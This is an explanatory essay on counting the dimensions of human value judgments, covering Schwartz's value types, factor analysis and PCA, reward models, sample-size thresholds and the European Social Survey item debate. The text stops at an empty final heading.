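# How Many Dimensions Do Human Value Judgments Have, and How Does the Answer Depend on the Questions Asked?

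## What is counted when researchers count the dimensions of values

A value judgment is a person's answer to a question about what is better, more important or more acceptable, such as whether obedience matters more than freedom or which of two chatbot replies is better. Psychologists, political scientists and, more recently, AI developers collect many such answers and try to summarise them with a few underlying quantities, called dimensions. The number they arrive at varies. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reduces cross-cultural variation in human belief systems to two dimensions: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes nineteen values in the answers of 6,059 people from ten countries.

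Much of the research starts from the ten types of values in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994), which defines values as goals that hold across situations and guide a person's life. The types are: power (status and control), achievement (success by social standards), hedonism (pleasure), stimulation (novelty and challenge), self-direction (independent thought and action), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself), conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others), tradition (respect for inherited customs) and security (safety and stability). They form a circle in which neighbouring types are compatible and opposite types conflict. For example, pursuing personal success tends to get in the way of helping others. The circle lies on a plane, so two dimensions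 are enough to place all ten types, and researchers can divide the same circle into fewer types or into nineteen without adding a dimension.

### The table of judgments

Researchers calculate most of these numbers from a table. Each row is a person, each column is an item to be judged, such as a value word, a short portrait, a dilemma or a pair of AI responses, and each cell holds that person's judgment of that item. For example, if four colleagues each rate the same four lunch dishes from 0 to 10, the table has four rows and four columns, with a rating in each cell.

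| | Hot curry | Mild chilli | Buttered noodles | Apple pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Ben | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Chloe | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Dev | 1 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| *Average* | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Subtracting each dish's average from its column leaves only the disagreements. Ana's row becomes +4, +2, −2, 0 and Ben's becomes +2, +1, −1, 0. Dev's row is Ana's with the signs flipped, and Chloe's is Ben's with the signs flipped. All four rows are multiples of one pattern, (2, 1, −1, 0), so that pattern and one number per person (+2 for Ana, +1 for Ben, −1 for Chloe, −2 for Dev) reproduce every disagreement in the table.

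That number could fairly be called "taste for spice", although nobody asked the colleagues about spice. It is a latent dimension, an unobserved quantity that a researcher infers because it accounts for a pattern across many judgments. The entries of the pattern are called loadings, and they measure how much each item's rating changes with the latent dimension. Curry has a loading of 2, apple pie has 0, and noodles have −1 because people who like spice rate them lower. The rank of a table is its number of independent directions, which is the most dimensions it can show. This table has rank two before the shared averages are subtracted, because they add a direction, and rank one afterwards.

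Real answers contain noise. Ana might give the curry an 8 on another day, and such noise usually raises the rank to the maximum the table's size allows, so rank alone is no longer informative. Principal component analysis (PCA) deals with this by finding the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. The analyst keeps the first few directions, which capture at least as much of the variance as any other set of the same size. Factor analysis works from the correlations between items. It models each judgment as the item's loading times the person's position on a latent dimension, plus a part specific to that item, plus random error. The analyst then looks for a small number of latent dimensions that would produce the correlations in the data.

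Neither method settles on its own how many dimensions to keep. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a study of how people rate chatbots, began with thirty ratings and a theory that five factors lay behind them. The theory failed, with an estimated correlation of 1.006 between "task effectiveness" and "reasoning". The maximum is 1, so the ratings did not separate the two. When the researchers let the data suggest the factors, the three-factor and five-factor versions both gave impossible estimates, in which the factors explained more than 100% of an item's variance. They kept four. A common rule of thumb, which retains every factor that accounts for more variance than a single item does, also pointed to four. That is a defensible answer for those thirty ratings, but the three-factor failure is hard to attribute to too many factors, since four worked better. Some problematic items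 may have caused it.

### Pairwise comparisons and reward models

Instead of asking for a rating, AI developers often ask a person to pick the better of two items, which is called a pairwise comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and recommends checking a recent source. The person prefers the longer answer.

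The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each item a score r and sets the chance that a person chooses A over B at

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

When two options have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73 percent, and a two-point lead to 88 percent. Because these probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, adding a hundred points to every score changes none of them. Comparisons can therefore identify, in the statistical sense, the differences between scores but not their absolute level.

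A reward model is a model that developers train on human choices to score AI responses. They usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final output layer with a part that returns a single number. For each recorded comparison, the model scores both responses, and the formula converts the gap into a probability for the person's choice. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose a person chose the Ramaphosa answer, but the untrained model scores it one point below the Zuma answer. The person's choice then gets a probability of 27 percent, and the penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, is 1.31. If training puts the Ramaphosa answer two points ahead, the penalty drops to 0.13. Developers then use the trained model's scores to train the chatbot.

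In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a single number, calculated as a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text. A mid-sized model such as LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these features. The two answers about South Africa differ in accuracy, length, caution and helpfulness. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that the choice alone does not show which difference drove it, and that the standard Bradley–Terry set-up treats all of these differences as equally plausible causes.

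### Four quantities with one name

"Dimensionality" in this literature can mean at least four things, and a small value of one is compatible with a large value of another.

The colleagues at the lunch table differed from one another in one independent way, so the table had one between-person dimension. Apple pie added nothing to that count because everybody gave it an 8. If a panel of judges scores essays on ten criteria and agrees perfectly, all their rows are identical, subtracting the averages leaves a table of zeros, and the panel has no between-person dimensions. But their shared judgment depends on ten features, and predicting their verdict on a new essay requires knowing all ten. Those features are item dimensions, the independent ways in which the judged items differ from one another. There can also be more between-person dimensions than item dimensions. Cups of tea that vary only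 in sugar have one item dimension, but the drinkers may differ in how much sugar they like best, in how quickly their liking falls off on either side, and in whether they would drink it very sweet or unsweetened but nothing in between.

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, separates the two quantities within one model, fitted to judgments of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes by about 20,000 people. Every item has eight coordinates that are the same for all raters. Every person has four numbers that determine how they weigh those coordinates, which the model infers from a small sample of their judgments. The simplest version omits the personal numbers, which makes it the case of the unanimous panel, with eight item dimensions and no between-person ones. For faces, letting people differ in emphasis improved predictions for raters who were not in the training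 data, but also letting them reverse the direction of a preference added almost nothing. For artworks, however, 28 percent of raters fell on the opposite side from the population as a whole along the line from abstract to figurative. Because Higashi set the eight and the four in advance, the results show what form disagreement takes but not how many dimensions taste has.

Item dimensions can be numerous even when a short list looks sensible. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model propose ten named dimensions for moral dilemmas (such as privacy), ten for films and fifteen for wines. These captured 14 to 17 percent of the variation among the options' text embeddings, about half of what PCA captures with the same number of directions. Even the best ten or fifteen directions would therefore miss most of the variation. The percentages are not based on human choices, however, and much of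 what distinguishes two options may be irrelevant to how anyone judges them.

Economists have also counted the orderings needed to explain one person's inconsistent choices. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) discusses a diner who picks chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes yields both choices. Two rankings do, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without, perhaps because frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen. The paper's measure is the smallest number of orderings such that each chosen option ranks highest on its menu in at least one of them. This number can be large even when the behaviour is simple. A polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake attends only to size, and if all the guests do the same, they don't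 differ from one another. Yet a theorem in the paper shows that explaining this habit takes three orderings for eight slices and ten for a thousand.

This measure needs menus of different sizes. With pairs alone, two orderings always suffice, because for each pair either an ordering or its reverse puts the chosen item on top. Inconsistency in pairwise data shows up as a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Bradley–Terry scores cannot favour all three of those choices, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that preferences cannot be represented by any reward model if and only if they contain a cycle, and that any longer cycle implies one among three responses. A cycle can arise even when each person is consistent. If one person ranks the responses A, B,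 C, another B, C, A and another C, A, B, then majorities of two to one produce the cycle. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for cycles by giving each response a list of numbers instead of a single score, with Bradley–Terry as a special case.

Finally, some writers mean the length of a full description of human values. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI that must do the right thing without further guidance from humans would need preferences containing a large amount of data. This could be true even if values have very few dimensions in the other senses. A reader of the essay *value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* illustrated the difference with elephants. A language model may well represent "elephant" along one internal direction, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. Similarly, a number along a "goodness"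 direction is useful only to a system that already has the concept.

### A fact about people or a product of the questions

Most published counts of value dimensions are between-person counts, or similar counts that compare whole countries instead of people. The population view holds that the count is a fact about the people: they differ in two ways, or ten, and researchers can find out how many with a good questionnaire. The elicitation view holds that the count results from how researchers obtain the judgments, including the items, how abstract they are and the format of the answers. Asking the same people different questions can test these views. The number should stay the same if the population view is right, at least once the questions cover the full range of values, and change if the elicitation view is right.

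Some evidence favours the population view. The same two dimensions have appeared in successive waves of the World Values Survey since the early 1980s, although this would be expected on either view because the survey keeps asking similar questions. In a better test, Schwartz's collaborators added values from their own cultures to the standard list of 56 in nineteen samples. Nearly all the additions fell among the existing ten types. The exception was four values about good citizenship, which formed a separate region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students.

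The number of dimensions researchers find can depend on how the survey items were chosen. Milton Rokeach, whose survey of 36 values preceded Schwartz's, concluded that the 36 were unlikely to reduce to a smaller number of factors. But according to Schwartz, Rokeach had chosen them to correlate with one another as little as possible. Factor analysis groups items by their correlations, so a list stripped of overlapping items will tend to look irreducible, whoever answers it. Schwartz's own count of ten values also depends on a researcher's choice, since he treats values as a continuum and calls its division into ten "arbitrary".

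Still, the questions cannot be the whole explanation, because Higashi found a much smaller share of people on the opposite side from the majority when a different sample of raters judged the same artworks.

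## Why people, items and sample size all affect the count

One number per person and one loading per dish were enough to reproduce every disagreement in the lunch table. Suppose now that two things about a person matter, the weight they give to honesty and the weight they give to kindness, and that they judge statements instead of dishes. Each statement has two loadings. "Hand back excess change" might have a loading of 1 on honesty and 0 on kindness. Measured from the statement's average, as before, a person's judgment is

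judgment = honesty weight × honesty loading + kindness weight × kindness loading + noise.

For all people and items together, this becomes R = UVᵀ + E. R is the table of judgments, U has one row of weights per person, V has one row of loadings per item, and E is the noise. The raised T means that V's rows become columns. Each entry of UVᵀ multiplies one person's weights by the matching loadings of one item and adds up the products.

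An analyst sees only R. From it the analyst can calculate the covariance of any two items, a measure of how far people's answers to them rise and fall together. In the model, that covariance depends on the loadings of the two items and on how the weights vary in the population. If S is the small table of the weights' variances and covariances, the covariances of all the items form the table

VSVᵀ + noise,

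which is also how Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, write the standard factor model. The noise adds only to each item's own variance, because errors on different items are unrelated.

PCA computes its directions from this table. Each direction has an eigenvalue, the variance of people's answers along it. The number of nonzero eigenvalues of VSVᵀ is its rank, which is the number of between-person dimensions the answers would show without noise. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any matrix in it, because multiplication can combine or erase directions but never adds one. The count therefore cannot exceed the rank of S, the number of independent ways in which these people's weights vary, or the rank of V, the number of independent directions in these items' loadings.

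### The same result in educational testing

Test researchers reached this conclusion in multidimensional item response theory, which models the chance of a given answer from several characteristics of the person and several of the item. In *Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Reckase (2009) treats every answer as an interaction between the person and the item. On this account, the number of dimensions in test data is either the number of ways the test takers vary or the number of ways the items are sensitive to variation, whichever is smaller. A calculus test given to seven-year-olds won't reveal a dimension of calculus knowledge, because none of them knows any calculus and so they don't differ in it.

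The items matter just as much. In one of Reckase's examples, pupils have to pick which of four things is a chemical reaction, and the right answer is burning wood. If the test's author replaced "burning wood" with "silage", which is fermented animal feed, pupils from farming areas would have an advantage. Answers would then depend on a difference between pupils that already existed but had no effect on their answers to the original question.

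The count can't exceed the smaller of the two numbers, but it can fall below it. For example, if each person's kindness weight is the exact negative of their honesty weight, and every item has a loading of 0.7 on both, the two contributions cancel for everyone. The people vary in one way and the items are sensitive in one way, but the count is zero because the answers don't differ between people.

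The count also depends on how the analyst assumes answers relate to a latent dimension. Kao's (2007) dissertation, *The New Goodness-of-Fit Index for the Multidimensional Item Response Model*, cites a proof that a single dimension can account for any set of test answers if the chance of a correct answer is allowed to fall as ability rises. Researchers normally don't allow this, because such a dimension would be very hard to interpret.

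### Two populations and two sets of items

A small example shows both ceilings at work. In population 1, the honesty and kindness weights are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. In population 2, each person's two weights are identical, so anyone who cares a lot about honesty cares exactly as much about kindness. Item set A has two statements about honesty, with loadings (1, 0), and two about kindness, with loadings (0, 1). Item set B has four statements that involve both equally, such as "tell a friend gently that their business plan won't work", and all four have loadings (0.7, 0.7). Without noise, the nonzero eigenvalues are:

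| | Item set A | Item set B |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 (weights uncorrelated) | 2 and 2 | 3.92 |
| Population 2 (weights identical) | 4 | 7.84 |

When population 1 judges set A, the two honesty statements have a covariance of 1 with each other and 0 with the kindness statements. Each pair produces an eigenvalue of 2. When the same people judge set B, every answer equals 0.7 times the sum of the person's two weights, so someone who cares only about honesty gives the same answers as someone who cares only about kindness, but just as strongly. All the covariances are 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98, and the four items produce a single eigenvalue of 4 × 0.98 = 3.92. In population 2, all four answers to set A equal the person's one weight, and all four answers to set B equal 1.4 times that weight, so the eigenvalues are 4 for set A and 4 × 1.96 = 7.84 for set B.

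Only one of the four cells shows two dimensions. A study of population 1 using set B and a study of population 2 using set A would both find one dimension, and their results would look alike. Different statements could reveal the missing dimension in the first study, but no number of statements about honesty and kindness would reveal it in the second. So the elicitation view is right about the first study, and the population view is right about the second.

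The people in population 2 may still understand honesty and kindness as quite separate values. Reckase's example of towns along Interstate 55 between St. Louis and Chicago is similar. The towns differ in both latitude and longitude, but the mile marker alone is enough to locate any of them. Set B also has a counterpart in test theory. Kao reports Reckase's view that items requiring the same mixture of several abilities will probably produce one-dimensional data.

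The two explanations are seldom so easy to separate in real data. Ackerman, Gierl and Walker (2003), in *Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory to Evaluate Educational and Psychological Tests*, asked two experienced reviewers to examine a 35-question mathematics test for fourteen-year-olds in Alberta. The reviewers concluded that all the questions required general mathematical ability and that six also required spatial ability. The answers of 6,000 students gave this only weak support. An index of how far the questions depart from a single dimension was 0.13, where values below 0.10 count as one-dimensional and values above 1.00 as strongly multidimensional. The six questions never formed a group of their own. The reviewers may have misjudged those questions, or they may have been right and the two abilities were hard to distinguish in the answers because students who are good at mathematics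 also tend to be good at spatial reasoning.

### Noise and the size of the sample

Most pairs of weights are correlated, but not perfectly. Suppose that honesty and kindness correlate at 0.95, that each weight has a variance of 1, and that every answer contains noise of variance 1. Most of the variation between people is in how much they care about both values together, which has a variance of 1.95 in S, and a little is in whether they favour one over the other, which has a variance of 0.05. With m statements of each kind, all of the type in set A, the item covariances have a first eigenvalue of 1.95m + 1 and a second of 0.05m + 1. The remaining eigenvalues reflect only noise and equal 1. The second eigenvalue is 1.1 with two statements of each kind and 2.0 with twenty.

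These are the values for an entire population, and a sample distorts them. If 100 people answer 40 completely unrelated items, every true eigenvalue is 1, but chance typically moves the sample correlation between two items about 0.1 away from zero. PCA finds the combinations of items in which these chance correlations reinforce each other, so the eigenvalues calculated from the sample spread out, from about 0.14 to about 2.66. For p items and n respondents, the upper edge of this range is (1 + √(p/n))².

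A real dimension has to be strong enough to stand out from that spread. In the words of the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), its eigenvalue "pops out" of the noise. With noise of variance 1, this happens when the true eigenvalue is greater than

1 + √(p/n),

as *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) sets out. Below this threshold, the sample eigenvalue settles at the edge of the noise and carries no information about the strength of the dimension, according to Sakuma and Valeau (2026), in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes*. They credit the discovery to Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. For honesty and kindness correlated at 0.95, the comparison looks like this:

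| Items | Respondents | Second eigenvalue | Threshold | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.2 | missed |
| 16 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.4 | borderline |
| 40 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.63 | found |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.06 | found |

The people and the kinds of statement are the same in every row. In this example, the second dimension passes the threshold when the number of answers (items times respondents) exceeds 1,600, so adding either items or respondents helps. If the correlation between the weights is ρ, the number of answers must exceed 4/(1 − ρ)², which is 16 at a correlation of 0.5 and 40,000 at 0.99. Two studies can therefore report different counts just because one was larger, even if people's values and the topics the researchers asked about were the same.

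Mathematicians prove the threshold for the limit in which the numbers of items and respondents both grow indefinitely while their ratio stays fixed, so it is only illustrative for four items. If the number of respondents grows much faster than the number of items, the threshold disappears, as Sakuma and Valeau note, and every real dimension eventually becomes visible. With only 100 respondents, however, the second dimension in the four-item study would be hard to detect even without the threshold, because the sampling error of an eigenvalue near 1 is about 0.15, larger than the 0.1 gap between that dimension and the noise.

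A dimension that counts as found may still be hard to detect reliably and poorly estimated. In the 40-item study, the large-sample formulas put the second sample eigenvalue at about 2.8, give or take 0.22, while noise alone can produce eigenvalues up to about 2.66, so many samples would leave an analyst in doubt. The direction that PCA finds also has a squared overlap of only 0.43 with the true one, which puts it about 49 degrees off. An analyst could be right that a second dimension exists and still describe it badly, because the loadings used to name it would be largely noise.

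### Scree plots and parallel analysis

In practice nobody knows the true eigenvalues, so researchers use various methods to decide how many dimensions to keep. These methods count different things.

A scree plot shows the sample eigenvalues in descending order. The analyst judges by eye where a steep drop turns into a gentle slope and keeps the dimensions before that point. In the 40-item study, the plot would start at about 40, fall to 2.8 and then slope gradually down through the noise, so most people would count one dimension.

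When answers are standardised, the rule of thumb that pointed to four factors in the study of chatbot ratings means keeping every eigenvalue above 1. This would be sensible if noise eigenvalues were all exactly 1, but in a sample some are larger by chance. With 40 unrelated items and 100 respondents, about 17 eigenvalues would exceed 1, so applying the rule would give about 17 dimensions where there are none.

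Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the fixed cut-off with a simulated one. The analyst shuffles each column of the table separately, so that Ana's rating of the curry might end up in the same row as Dev's rating of the noodles. This preserves the spread of answers to each item but breaks the connections between items. The analyst repeats the shuffle many times and calculates the eigenvalues of each shuffled table. The first dimension is kept if its eigenvalue is greater than, for example, 95 percent of the first eigenvalues from the shuffled tables. The analyst then compares the second real eigenvalue with the second shuffled ones, and continues until a real eigenvalue fails the test. The count is the number of dimensions stronger than unrelated items with the same spreads would produce.

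*The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) examines whether a single general ability explains how AI models score on different benchmarks. With six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, which passed the rule of thumb but fell below the cut-off of 1.92 from shuffled data, so parallel analysis rejected it.

*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) cites a comparison of twenty methods in which parallel analysis and its variants did best. But parallel analysis can miss weaker dimensions when the first is strong, a problem that Dobriban and Owen describe as shadowing and that matters for studies of values. Shuffling breaks up the first dimension without removing its variance, which then counts as noise and raises the eigenvalue that every later dimension must exceed. In the 40-item study, half of each item's variance of 2 comes from the weights, nearly all of it from the first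 dimension. The shuffled tables would therefore produce eigenvalues of up to about 5.3, and the second dimension, at 2.8, would be missed even though it is above the theoretical threshold. Any survey in which some people rate everything as important and others rate everything lower has a strong first dimension like this.

Dobriban and Owen's remedy is to subtract each dimension once it has passed and recalculate the bar from what is left. In the 40-item study, this would lower the bar to about 2.6, and the second dimension would just clear it. The remedy can also go badly wrong. Dobriban and Owen applied four versions of parallel analysis to the same table of genetic data, which covered 1,043 people and 9,730 genetic markers. The ordinary version found 212 dimensions, and a version that calculates the bar by formula instead of by shuffling found 122. With subtraction, each dimension removed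 lowered the bar for the next, and the count reached 1,042, the most that the table could have. A version with a stricter bar, which counts only dimensions whose directions can be estimated accurately from the data, found 4. Dobriban and Owen regard 4 as cautious because they could see some structure in at least the first eight dimensions. The true number is unknown, so these results don't show which version came closest.

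### Predicting held-out answers

Another approach is to hide some of the answers, fit models with different numbers of dimensions to the rest, and keep the number that predicts the hidden answers best. This can also guide the choice of rank for a reward model. It takes some care with a table of judgments, because there is no separate outcome to predict, and *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) points out that it then isn't obvious what "prediction error" should mean. The analyst can't infer a person's weights if all of that person's answers are hidden, but if the weights are inferred from the same answers the model is supposed to predict, extra dimensions always improve the fit.

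Owen and Wang (2015), in *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis*, solve this by hiding only the answers that a chosen group of people gave to a chosen group of items. Those people's other answers are used to estimate their positions on the dimensions, and other people's answers to the chosen items are used to estimate how those items relate to the dimensions. In simulations, this method came closer than the other methods tested, including parallel analysis, to the number of dimensions that best recovers the noise-free judgments.

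That number can be smaller than the true one, and Owen and Wang don't treat this as a defect. They sort dimensions by strength. The weakest are undetectable. An analyst can detect slightly stronger ones, but these are "harmful" because the analyst estimates their directions so poorly that including them makes the reconstructed judgments worse. A dimension improves the reconstruction only if its strength is above a second, higher threshold.

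In the 40-item study, including the second dimension makes predictions worse. Without it, each person's squared error, summed over all 40 items, is about 1, which is all of that dimension's variance. Including it as PCA estimates it raises the error to about 2.6, because the estimate points in the wrong direction and noise inflates its size. Held-out prediction would therefore favour one dimension for a population that has two. That is a good answer for predicting these people's judgments from this much data, but it is wrong as a description of how they differ.

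Held-out prediction also works with pairwise comparisons, but the result may describe each chooser separately without measuring how choosers differ. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained AI agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes and recorded which of two objects each agent went for. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to fit one score per object, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 90 percent of the remaining pairs, so a single score per object describes one agent's choices fairly well.

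Describing a whole population of agents took more dimensions. When Brown and Young modelled the preferences of 298 agents from their training histories, the fit improved up to eight latent dimensions and then levelled off. The objects came in four colours and six shapes, which makes ten features. Because every object had exactly one colour and one shape, a model that adds a value for the colour to a value for the shape has at most nine independent dimensions. Testing more agents with these objects and this kind of model could not have raised the count above nine.

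### Near-duplicate items

Researchers often justify the number of dimensions they keep by the share of variance those dimensions explain. That share depends heavily on how many similar items the list contains. In population 1 with item set A, now with noise of variance 1, the four items have a total variance of 8 and eigenvalues of 3, 3, 1 and 1, so honesty and kindness each explain 37.5 percent. Adding six more statements about honesty that behave exactly like the first two raises the total variance to 20 and the honesty eigenvalue to 9, while the kindness eigenvalue stays at 3. Honesty now explains 45 percent of the variance and kindness 15 percent. An analyst who keeps only dimensions that explain at least a fifth of the variance would report two dimensions from the short list and one from the long list, although the people are the same and both lists cover the same two values.

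Near-duplicates can also create dimensions. Some of what the model treats as noise is a stable reaction to one statement. For example, people who have worked on a till may feel strongly about excess change, whatever they think of honesty in general. Suppose this reaction has a variance of 0.5. With a single statement about change, an analyst cannot distinguish it from random error. If the list contains ten rewordings of that statement, all ten share the reaction, and it contributes 5 to the variance along their common direction. If the list also includes other statements about honesty, factor analysis would then tend to report attitudes to excess change as a separate dimension. Questionnaire designers therefore affect the count when they decide how many statements to write about each value and how similar to make them.

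## Choosing items: how questionnaires merge and separate values

Since 2002 the European Social Survey has included a short version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person in two sentences, for example someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents say on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. The full questionnaire has 40 items, but the survey had space for only 21, so Schwartz used three for universalism and two for each of his other nine values.

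Eldad Davidov and colleagues then examined whether the answers still separated ten values. Davidov and Schmidt (2007) studied Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and two studies from 2008 covered 20 and 25 countries. All three used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher states in advance which items belong to which latent dimension and then estimates how strongly the dimensions correlate. Three pairs of values were almost impossible to tell apart. In the 20-country study, conformity correlated at 0.97 with tradition, universalism at 0.95 with benevolence, and power at 0.94 with achievement. In ten of those countries, the estimated correlation between conformity and tradition exceeded the possible maximum of 1, with a high of 1.59. Davidov and his colleagues therefore merged each pair, which left seven values.

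Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz’ Human Values Scale*, argued that the values did not need to be merged. They attributed the merger to the survey's choice of items and argued that other items from the same questionnaire would have kept the values separate.

### Why the correlations came out near 1

The correlations in dispute are between latent values, not between answers. In the factor model, an item from one value and an item from another correlate at

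first loading × second loading × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the two values. If both items belong to the same value, ρ is 1 and the items correlate at the product of their loadings.

Knoppen and Saris worked this through with British answers about power and achievement. The two power items correlated at 0.305, so if they are equally good measures, each has a loading of about 0.55, the square root of 0.305. The two achievement items correlated at 0.587, which gives loadings of roughly 0.75. A power item and an achievement item correlated at slightly more than 0.4. The model therefore requires

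0.4 = 0.55 × 0.75 × ρ,

and ρ must be about 0.97. The full estimate for Britain was 0.98, with 0.93 for Austria and 0.96 for the Netherlands.

The same reasoning gives an approximate formula for any two values with two items each:

ρ ≈ average correlation between items of different values ÷ √(correlation within one value × correlation within the other).

Dividing in this way corrects for noise. Careless answers shrink all the correlations between items, and the division restores the correlation between the values. But two power items can also correlate weakly because they are about different things, and then the correction is too large. The estimate even exceeds 1 when items from different values correlate more strongly, on average, than items from the same value.

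One of the survey's two power items describes wanting to be rich, while the other describes wanting respect and wanting people to do as one says. Among British respondents, the wealth item correlated more strongly with the two achievement items (0.41 and 0.44), which are about showing one's abilities and being successful, than with the respect item (0.31). Knoppen and Saris suggest that wealth may be a cause of power but not a direct measure of it. The survey left out the full questionnaire's third power item, which is about liking to be the leader and make the decisions.

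### The same students, different items

Two samples of German students, with 397 and 321 people, had answered all 40 items, so Knoppen and Saris could change the items while keeping the people the same. For each disputed pair of values, they estimated the correlation three times: with all the items for both values, with the items they believed the survey used, and with a few substitutes from the full list.

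| Pair of values | All items, after corrections | Survey's items | Substitute items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and achievement | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.52 |
| Conformity and tradition | 0.70 / 0.72 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.53 / 0.52 |
| Universalism and benevolence | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.56 |

Each cell gives the first sample and then the second. The corrections in the second column reassigned items that seemed to belong to the other value. When the wealth item could load on achievement as well as power, its loading on achievement was just over 0.5 in both samples, and its loading on power fell to 0.05 in one and 0.12 in the other. Two conformity items, about following rules and about obedience, moved to tradition, and an item about listening to people who are different moved from universalism to benevolence.

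For power and achievement, the substitution replaced only the wealth item with the one about being the leader. In the first sample, the average correlation between the power items and the achievement items barely changed, from 0.38 to 0.36, but the correlation between the two power items rose from 0.29 to 0.66. Had it stayed at 0.29, the formula would still have given a latent correlation of about 0.86 between power and achievement. So the two values separated mainly because the two power items became more alike, and only slightly because they became less like the achievement items.

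That supports the elicitation view, since the same students would have one value or two depending on a single portrait. But the higher correlation could mean either that the new items measure power better or that they measure something narrower twice. Wanting to be in charge and wanting to be the leader are nearly the same wish, and near-duplicates correlate strongly partly because people react to their shared wording.

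Knoppen and Saris accept the second reading for two of the three pairs. They think their power items measure power. But they think the two substitutes for universalism, which are about treating everyone justly, measure equality, and the two for tradition, which are about modesty and being satisfied with what one has, measure humility. Their analysis therefore shows that believing in equal treatment differs from wanting to help people close by. The universalism substitutes leave out tolerance and care for nature, which are also part of universalism.

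The evidence is also uneven across the pairs. The survey's universalism and benevolence items correlated at only about 0.7 among the German students, far below the 0.95 for 20 countries, so the choice of items can't fully explain the European figure. The students may have differed from the general population, or small differences in wording may have mattered. The test of tradition is less direct than it looks, because the portraits it used to represent the survey were about religion and custom, while the survey's own two items are about custom and modesty.

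Knoppen and Saris offered two options for anyone using the existing survey data. They could follow Davidov and keep four single values and three merged ones, or drop power, tradition and universalism and keep the other seven of the original ten. Both options give seven values, but the sets differ, so a reader would not know from the number alone what a study had measured.

### A wider sample and fifteen values

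Students are younger and better educated than most people, so the result needed a test in a broader group. Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz’ Portrait Value Questionnaire items*, used a representative national sample of 1,966 Germans aged 14 to 95. The co-authors, who included Schwartz and two of the researchers who had proposed the merger, largely agreed with the criticism. The wealth item again grouped with achievement, and several of the ten values again split: security into personal and national security, self-direction into intellectual openness and independence, and achievement into ambition and showing success.

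Conformity and tradition were the exceptions. When Beierlein and colleagues analysed the values one at a time, they did not find the groups of items that Knoppen and Saris had found within each of these two. Even with tradition reduced to religion and custom, and conformity split in two, the correlation between the values was 0.76. Some of the items apparently work differently among students than in the general population.

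Universalism split into concern for society and protection of nature, which correlated at 0.70. Concern for society correlated almost as strongly with benevolence, at 0.69. These correlations give about as much reason to split universalism in two as to separate it from benevolence.

Beierlein and colleagues then gave 325 students in Frankfurt 33 items, mostly shorter and more specific, from a questionnaire that Schwartz was developing. There were three items for each of eleven values, and no pair of values needed merging. Security and conformity had the highest correlation, at 0.58, while power and achievement correlated at only 0.37. Two choices helped separate the values. The researchers measured only one part each of achievement (ambition), security, self-direction and conformity, and they removed two items that belonged as much to a neighbouring value as to their own. One of these, about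 wanting people to admire one's achievements, was slightly more related to power than to achievement. Removing such items helps a questionnaire distinguish values, but it also removes evidence that the values overlap.

Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz say in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (2013) that the full set of 40 portraits has the same problem as the survey's 21. They proposed using the 40 to measure fifteen narrower values. Some portraits fitted none of the fifteen and matched no other portrait. The researchers took this as a sign that there are more than fifteen values, but a single item isn't enough to establish another value. An earlier, unpublished proposal by Knoppen and Saris used 22 of the same portraits to measure eleven values.

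### From ten values to nineteen

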